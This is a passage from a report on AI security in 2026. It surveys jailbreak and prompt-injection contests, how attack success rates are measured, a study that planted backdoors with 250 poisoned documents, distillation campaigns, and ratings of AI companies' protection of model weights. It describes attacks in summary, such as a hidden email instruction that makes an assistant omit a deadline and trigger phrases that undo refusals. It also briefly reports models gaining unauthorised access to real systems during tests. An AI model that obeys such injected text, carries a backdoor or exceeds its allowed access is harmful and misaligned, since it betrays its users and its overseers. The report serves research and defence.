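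Larger models did not reliably resist attacks better. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but did not show a matching gain in resistance. Extra reasoning time helped little. On Gray Swan's leaderboard, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 1.61 percent of the time without reasoning and 1.47 percent with it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan contest, limited to attacks through hidden instructions. This time, attackers usually also had to keep the user from noticing. For example, a marketing email might make an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

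Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a test of scientific knowledge tended to have slightly lower attack rates, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The pattern was clearer within Anthropic's Claude family, where the most capable model, Opus, did better than Sonnet, and Sonnet did better than Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

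They also reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of the sampled attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who can break the best-defended model can therefore probably break its competitors too. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

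AI companies sponsored both contests and received data on successful attacks, which they can use to train later models. This helps them fix weaknesses, but a new model may then score well on old attacks partly because it was trained on them.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 percent, to poison it. Researchers used to assume so, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. The paper's team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

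Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish whenever they were given a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

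The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. A 0.1 percent share of that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. The attack needed 250 documents, or 0.00016 percent of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. They found it again when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. After that poisoning, a model with 8 billion weights complied with harmful requests whenever they contained the trigger but still refused them otherwise.

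The result supports the view of Alhajjar and colleagues that training data poses the greatest overall risk. It also strengthens the SL5 Task Force's doubts about screening data, since a screen that removes 99.9 percent of planted material could still let through enough to create a backdoor. But frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is far simpler than one that sabotages code or serves a foreign state. The team also assumed that the attacker could get documents into the training set. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

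### Jailbreaks of models released in 2026

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tested whether four leading models would help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and specialists put together another 500. The team called an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas.

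| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by specialists | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. It is useful for comparing models, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit's summary, warns that it is not a market price. The gap between companies is the strongest finding, because all four models faced the same attacks. Timm and colleagues say that the weaker companies could close much of the gap with defences that their competitors already use, such as separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs. A newer version is not always safer. The specialists' attacks included ten universal jailbreaks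 for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas the number for Grok 4.5 was similar or higher.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks doesn't rule them out. If the attacks were a fair sample and 0.3 percent of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the team would have had about a 5 percent chance of finding none (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3 percent would be more than 300,000 jailbreaks. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Other researchers found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

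Some models have much weaker defences. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100 percent of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous version worked without changes.

The newest scores come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards:

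| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a public contest that Gray Swan held the same month, attack success rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attacks therefore still work on current models, though a single attempt rarely succeeds against the best of them.

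### Prompt injection by teams of AI agents

Early tests of prompt injection used a fixed list of attacks, which no longer worked on new frontier models by mid-2025. Later that year, researchers let the attacker revise each attack after seeing how it failed. The revised attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against twelve defences that had stopped nearly all earlier attacks. By autumn 2026, human attackers were struggling as well. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

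In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They used teams of AI agents as the attacker. The agents tried attacks in parallel, saw how the target responded, and shared notes and their best results. In each of 100 test scenarios, the target model was doing an ordinary job, and the attacker tried to make it take one specific action unrelated to that job. In one scenario, the attacker had to trick a model that was booking a tutoring session into recording someone's health data.

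Most of these actions were harmless, because a refusal to take a harmful action is hard to interpret. A model may refuse to delete a user's files because it noticed that deletion is harmful, even though it would generally follow hidden instructions. An irrelevant but harmless action tests only whether the model obeys text it should have treated as data.

The attacking agents reliably tricked models that had looked secure in earlier tests, and every target model resisted less well when the agents ran on a more capable model. A model's score can therefore worsen as attackers improve, even if the model itself does not change. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections around Gemini, so their results apply to the models and not to Google's finished products.

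### Seven success rates for one model

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It depends on what the testers count as an attempt and as a success, and on who is attacking. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

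Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example because several groups tested it. Dziemian and colleagues give three figures for it, and Cisco gives two in *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks.

| What the testers measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate |
|---|---|
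| All attempts in the second Gray Swan contest | 0.5% |
| Cisco's attacks in a single message | 2.2% |
| Attacks from the contest that had already broken some model | 2.5% |
| Strong prompt injections, one try | 4.7% |
| Cisco's attacks over several messages | 11.2% |
| Contest scenarios that somebody broke at least once | 35% |
| Strong prompt injections, up to 100 tries | 63% |

All seven can be correct. A company could truthfully advertise the first, and a critic could truthfully quote the last.

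Repeated tries account for the largest differences. Suppose an attack works 1 percent of the time and each try is independent of the others. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 tries, that chance rises to about 95 percent. An attacker who can automate the tries will care little whether the success rate per try is 1 percent or 0.5 percent, unless the developer notices the failures and closes the account.

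Real tries are not independent, however. Single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If tries were independent, 100 of them would have succeeded at least once in 99 percent of cases, but the measured figure was 63 percent. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If attacks succeed 2 percent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate is 1 percent, but 100 tries per scenario will succeed at least once in only about 43 percent of scenarios. Extrapolating from a single-try rate can therefore exaggerate the danger, so testers should measure repeated attacks directly.

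The choice of denominator can also change a success rate severalfold. In the second contest, participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. The totals in the paper on the first contest imply a rate of about 3.4 percent, but its results table gives 12.7 percent overall, and the paper does not explain the difference.

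An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers repeated harmful requests without any trick. A program that searched the answers for refusal phrases counted 100 percent of the requests as successful attacks, an AI model that read the answers counted 50 percent, and the researchers' own informal reading gave about 42 percent. The gap was smaller in *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection, where a model judged 19.6 percent of runs successful and a set of fixed rules judged 15.4 percent successful. Stricter testers use several judges. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an Italian institute counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI models agreed.

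Small differences in the set-up also affect results. Cisco found that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by 45 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 was added to the first Gray Swan contest late, when participants already knew what tended to work, so its attack success rate may be too high. Companies also report their own results in different ways. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, while Anthropic published a success rate of 31.5 percent for an attacker that adapted to its browser agent. VentureBeat points out that these numbers can't be used to rank the two products.

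A low rate can be a bad sign, since a model that refuses everything would score zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index published on 1 December, therefore also checks whether models answer harmless requests.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify the attacks

Two public catalogues give these weaknesses standard names, which helps security teams share findings even when attack success rates are not comparable. OWASP, a nonprofit community of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first, the poisoning of data and models fourth, and "excessive agency" sixth. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires.

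OWASP counts jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. Kurakin and colleagues treat them as different problems because in a jailbreak the user attacks the model, while in a prompt injection an outsider attacks the user through the model. The distinction matters for defence because a company can close the account of a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but an outsider who attacks through a web page has no account to close.

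Volunteers choose the entries on OWASP's list. For the first edition, in 2023, nearly 500 specialists wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Much like the rankings from expert panels, the order reflects what practitioners worry about rather than measured success rates.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue of attack techniques called ATLAS. It groups the techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as getting into a system, staying there or taking data out. Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the poisoning of training data have separate entries. The entries come from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security researchers, so they show that a technique is possible but not how common it is.

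If a malicious email made a company's assistant forward private files, the company could use OWASP's list to identify two faults: the assistant followed the email's instructions, and it had permission to send files it did not need to send. The company could use ATLAS to reconstruct the attacker's steps and look for places to interrupt them.

### From a successful attack to harm

One successful attack in an experiment is enough to prove that a weakness exists. If the experiment is fairly designed, it can also measure how often a given set of attackers succeeds. To estimate the harm in everyday use, researchers also need to know how many people attack, what the compromised system can do, and whether anyone stops the damage, and contests don't collect this information.

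Attackers in the second contest could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find this out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the averages include many clumsy attempts, and a criminal with a proven attack would send it to thousands of targets. Even at a success rate of 0.5 percent, 10,000 malicious emails would compromise about 50 assistants.

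The damage an attack causes depends mostly on what the assistant is allowed to do, which is one reason experts gave permission systems high priority. Willison (2026), a software developer, advises against using agents where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, even after a trial in which 6,000 attempts failed. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit an agent's powers and keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do.

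The harm from a jailbreak depends on the model's answer. A jailbroken model may give instructions that are wrong or that anyone could find in a library. FAR.AI's figures count answers that give practical help with a harmful request, but do not measure whether a beginner could build a weapon with them.

There is little agreement on how to judge this severity, although the judgement can have large consequences. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 in response to one cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic has since published a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

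In other areas, developers mostly grade reports themselves by criteria they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to play down outsiders' findings. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal routes for reporting jailbreaks, and both required researchers to sign confidentiality agreements for weapons-related ones. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, warn every affected company at once, and publish how long each one took to fix it. Such records would show how long a known weakness stays open in a product that people are using, which contests cannot show.

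## Outside ratings of AI companies' security

Anyone can buy access to a public model and attack it, but outsiders can rarely test the servers where a company keeps the weights. Most attempts to rate a company's security therefore begin with the documents it has published, and several groups have scored these. In December 2026 the Financial Times also described reviews that placed two companies on RAND's scale of security levels.

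### Scoring published safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Six other companies had made the promise but had not published a framework.

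The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. Security comes under risk treatment, where SaferAI looks for *containment measures*, the information security controls that stop someone from stealing a model or the model from copying itself outside the company's systems. Risk treatment also covers safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model is safe if those measures fall short, and monitoring after release.

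SaferAI wants each framework to link a measure of danger to a measure of protection. A company might write that once a model can give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, its weights must have SL3 protection, and that development will stop until they do. Outsiders could later check whether the company had kept that commitment, which they could not do with a promise to "maintain appropriate security".

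SaferAI gives a company's framework 0 percent on a criterion the framework does not mention, 10 percent for a bare acknowledgement, 25 percent for a partial answer, and 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps. The higher marks are 75, 90 and 100 percent. A framework that says "we may consider" scores lower than one that says "we will". One researcher gave the first scores for risk treatment, and two others checked every company's scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company can dispute any one of them.

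| Company | Risk treatment (includes security) | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 20% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 23% | 18% |
| Meta | 20% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 16% |
| Cohere | 12% | 8% |
| Magic | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 8% | 10% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% |

The risk treatment column is closer to a security rating than the overall score is, but it also counts a company's misuse filters. The overall score can hide large differences in risk treatment. xAI and Nvidia both got 16 percent overall, although Nvidia's risk treatment score was almost three times xAI's.

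Anthropic's score of 41 percent measures how close its written framework comes to an ideal that no AI company has reached, not the share of thieves the company would stop. A framework that combined the best answer any company gave to each criterion would still score only 54 percent for risk treatment. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and says that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

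SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third overall. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment but doesn't assess how good the commitment is. A company can earn points for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an outside audit and then choosing a weak auditor. Companies also sometimes break their commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published description of a model and its test results), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

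### Two broader scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The index covers more than frameworks, and the edition that SaferAI compared with its own work had 33 indicators in six domains. The December 2025 edition gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. None of its domains is devoted to security, so a company's grade is a poor measure of how well it protects its model weights.

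The scorecards disagree about some companies. SaferAI rates Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind higher, and AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI says this is because the other two also count factors such as safety research, while it counts only the commitments in each company's framework, and Google DeepMind's framework uses more discretionary language. Small scoring changes could also reverse SaferAI's order. If all 65 of its criteria had equal weight, raising three of Google DeepMind's scores from 25 to 50 percent would add about 1.2 points to its total and put it ahead of Meta.

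Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at weights in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* From July 2023, companies had promised the Biden administration, among other things, to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights. They scored 16 companies on public evidence that the companies had kept their promises. The average score was 52 percent overall but 17 percent for the security of weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83 percent.

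The 16 companies averaged 17 percent, but 11 of them scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent (17 × 16 ÷ 5). A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the scores mainly separate companies that had published something relevant from those that had not. A company that scored zero may have had a well-secured server and not disclosed it, or it may have had little or no protection.

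### The reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic near SL3

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that Reuters could not independently verify the report.

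One source, Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record. A former official of the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, she told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her in full. Retellings of the story differ slightly on the rating. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, puts both companies at level three or slightly below it, as the Financial Times did, while the summary above Mehta's article puts both below it.

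Anthropic objected to how the newspaper characterised the assessments. According to Faisal, the company said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is serious because much of what RAND requires at SL3 can't be seen from outside. Reviewers would need to know, for example, how many people can copy the weights and how much data a researcher can take off a secure server. Former employees might tell them, but that information could be months out of date.

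Without access to a company, reviewers can rate its security too low or too high. They might miss a control that the company has never described, or credit the company for one that staff routinely bypass. Anthropic's objection is therefore a reason to treat the rating as uncertain, but it doesn't show that the true level is higher. The two unnamed people don't settle the question either, because both may have been describing the same RAND reviews. In that case, they could confirm what the reviewers concluded but would add no separate evidence about the companies.

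The meaning of the ratings also depends on whether the reviewers judged the companies by which attackers they could stop or by RAND's list of measures. A company that lacked one measure would be "just below SL3" on the list, even if no criminal gang could get in. A red team that copied the weights would be much stronger evidence that the company fell short, but nothing in these accounts suggests that RAND's reviewers attacked either company.

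*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article by attacksurfaceai, also describes the security of frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. This second source adds only a little confidence, since people who write about the subject read the same documents and often talk to the same specialists.

The reviews would matter more if they had underrated the companies on SL3 but were right about every higher level. Nobody in these accounts argues that either company could reliably keep out a capable state. The dispute is about whether they have fully reached SL3, which was never meant to stop such an attacker.

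On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threatened existing encryption, which made the rating more alarming. Faisal points out that a foreign state could steal such discoveries. Protecting only the weights would not prevent this.

Mehta reports that Rosen thinks better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the laboratories. Neither suggestion depends on whether the companies are at SL3 or slightly below it.

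### What the companies say about themselves

The strongest support for the reviews comes from Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers of its models published in August 2026. Faisal reports that the company described its security for models at or above the capability of Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. It counted two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of zero-days (several unknown software flaws exploited one after another). It also said that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security, and that it was investing heavily to reach that level. Mehta's summary of the report agrees on both kinds of attacker.

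Anthropic can exclude states and still meet SL3. Whether it can also exclude insiders depends on what it means by "sophisticated". If it means an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited and trained, that attacker belongs to RAND's higher classes, and Anthropic could still be at SL3. If it means any skilled employee with privileged access who decides to steal the weights, Anthropic is below SL3 by its own account. Rosen's phrase "not even fully" would fit the second reading.

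Anthropic's claim about the rest of the industry deserves more doubt than its claim about itself, because the company cannot inspect its competitors' systems and has a commercial reason to say that nobody else is safer. The claim about the industry is still plausible, because RAND thought in 2024 that equipment needed for the highest security level did not yet exist.

The *Risk Report* also treats securing model weights as protection against the model itself. An appendix on blocking harmful actions by Anthropic's models inside the company covers it alongside sandboxes (closed test environments) and reviews of code changes.

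Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published plans that are harder to compare with this. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to recommend security of roughly SL2 for a model that could greatly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These were targets for models that reached a given capability, and the framework did not report what level the company had achieved.

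OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed security controls, such as access management and independent audits, that the company must have for its more dangerous models. It did not map these controls to RAND's security levels, so even if OpenAI followed the framework fully, outsiders could not tell whether its security met SL2 or SL3.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been strengthening their defences. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that both are recruiting from American intelligence agencies, OpenAI reportedly from the CIA. These recruits understand how states operate, which should help, but their work may take months or years to make models harder to steal.

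### When an honest company scores worse

A security score based on public disclosure depends on both how much a company protects and how much it discloses. Suppose a rater has a list of ten security measures. One company has taken eight of them but publicly describes only three, so it scores 30 percent. Another has taken five and describes them all, so it scores 50 percent. The rater has made no mistake, but the company with fewer measures ranks higher.

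Companies have legitimate reasons to say little about security. A detailed description of who can copy the weights, and how, would help an attacker choose a target. Companies also face legal risk. Under California's SB-53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though SaferAI notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less, which would lower its score even though its security stayed the same.

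SaferAI responds that companies should document these practices publicly, and that a low score still means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair judgement of the framework, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of two companies is easier to steal from.

Incident reports have the same problem, and a company that discloses a flaw can look less safe than a competitor that has the same flaw but publishes no risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key, and used it to run models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the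 company's most capable models. The contractors did not take any model weights.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the August report as mildly good news because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He made this conditional on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't check that, because they don't know what share of its faults a company has admitted.

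An actual break-in avoids this problem because it does not rely on the company's description of itself. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. This is stronger evidence of a weakness than an omission from a written policy, but it is not enough to place OpenAI on RAND's scale. That would require knowing how close the researchers got to the model weights and what an attacker with more time or money could have done. The break-in also cannot be used to compare companies unless someone makes a similar attempt on the others.

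### What evaluators with inside access can see and publish

An outsider allowed to inspect a company's systems could judge its security separately from its candour, but would have to keep the company's secrets. For example, Anthropic gave the evaluator METR all the text it had redacted from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers could not see the missing passages, but an outsider had judged whether there was a good reason to hide them.

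METR received more information for a later review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR had already seen five passages withheld from the public. Anthropic then gave it a private supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and details of a survey of how staff used its models. METR could publish its conclusions, but much of the evidence behind them stayed private.

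METR was checking claims about whether models could automate research, not reviewing security. It could not learn from the documents on that list whether a dishonest engineer could copy the weights. Readers who know only that METR "has access to Anthropic" might assume it had reviewed security. To rate security, evaluators would need records of who opens the weights, the rules the servers actually enforce, and permission to attack the servers. Most evaluators specialise in models, so they might also need to hire security specialists.

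In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic says it plans to work with METR on an independent review of incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". The review could show how well the company and its contractors confine a model during testing, but not how well Anthropic protects model weights from theft, which involves different servers and staff.

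Confidentiality is also a bigger obstacle for security than for most other subjects. METR can usually publish the details when it finds that a model is more capable than its developer believed, but a reviewer who finds an open route to the weights would help a thief by publishing the details before the company closes it. Readers may therefore see very little. In an earlier risk report, for example, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including its title, immediately before the appendix on the notable controls that protect its weights.

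Reviewers could still publish a useful result without the details. They could state which class of attacker they considered, whether they inspected the controls or tried to break them, how much access they had, the date of the review, and whether the company had fixed the urgent faults. Attackers would learn almost nothing from this, and it would have answered most of the questions that the Financial Times's report left open. The auditing protocols that Gekker and colleagues' panel ranked highly could require such a statement, provided the company under review could not remove an unfavourable verdict.

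## Recorded incidents and surveys of organisations

By late 2026, attackers had used enough of the routes described in the assessments that publicly recorded incidents provided a partial check on them. Several well-known attacks happened before the assessments that describe them, so those assessments did not predict them.

### Leaked and stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, although AI companies had suffered other breaches. In the 2026 cases described below, intruders accessed models, passwords, code and customer data, but nobody has confirmed that they copied a frontier model's weights.

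Before RAND published its list of attack vectors, two companies had lost control of model weights through people who received them legitimately. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The compressed copy still worked, which supports RAND's later advice to assume that a thief can use a much smaller version of the file.

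Insiders told Gladstone AI that states regularly steal weights. The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against this claim if such thefts often become public. If each theft had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, independently of the others, five thefts would all stay secret 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), but thirty would all stay secret only about 4 percent of the time. If the chance were 1 percent, thirty thefts would all stay secret about 74 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, but RAND's experts thought it was low for top-level state attacks, so the lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against frequent theft by criminals than against theft by a capable state.

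### Distillation by six Chinese companies

The best-documented way of copying American models is to collect their answers, which does not require access to the weights. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and were collecting its models' answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had set up over 24,000 fake accounts. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

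Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A busy customer could easily produce that many, so a limit on each account would do little to stop distillation. The company has to detect that thousands of accounts are working together.

The White House took up the complaint in a memo that April. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities over time. Commentary in Lawfare expressed doubt that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

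In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that accused six companies by name. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives these details:

| Company | American models or products targeted | What the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Organised campaigns since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, used for its Kimi models |
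| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Distillation in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude Code | Extraction of reasoning and training data; attempted prompt injection |
| StepFun | – | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens by mid-2026 |

The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying information, and through a grey market of relay services known as transfer stations. When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. They also used jailbreaks that asked a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because that reasoning is especially useful for training and developers usually hide it.

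The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse the government of ordering them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Much of the evidence is in the logs of American developers, who compete with these companies and want the government's help against them. The reports of the campaigns are credible, because three developers reported similar attacks and the agencies gave dates and models for several companies, but it is harder to judge how much the campaigns contributed to the finished Chinese models.

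The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. They also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had obtained this way. Distillation supplied too little text to be the core of the training data by volume. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* reports that the agencies put the total taken at billions of tokens, while the largest model in the data-poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, which was small by commercial standards, needed 260 billion. Distilled answers would matter more in later training, when developers teach a model to reason and write code, abilities that several of the companies allegedly targeted.

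RAND listed this way of copying a model in 2024, before the campaigns in the advisory began. Its experts gave criminal groups and ordinary state operations a 20 to 40 percent chance of succeeding with it. The campaigns do not disprove that estimate, because attackers can collect millions of answers without reproducing the model. The researchers surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues ranked work on preventing such copying near the bottom. They were judging severe harms and what a small grant could achieve, so the low ranking may have been reasonable, but it was a poor guide to what attackers would do next.

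Among other measures, the agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would get worse answers and never know. Many customers could be affected. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a distiller, a detector that caught 99 percent of distillers but also flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about ten honest customers for every distiller it caught.

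*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a flaw in OpenAI's software that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. This could make distillation cheaper, so developers may have to protect their models' reasoning as well as their answers.

### Employees who took secrets

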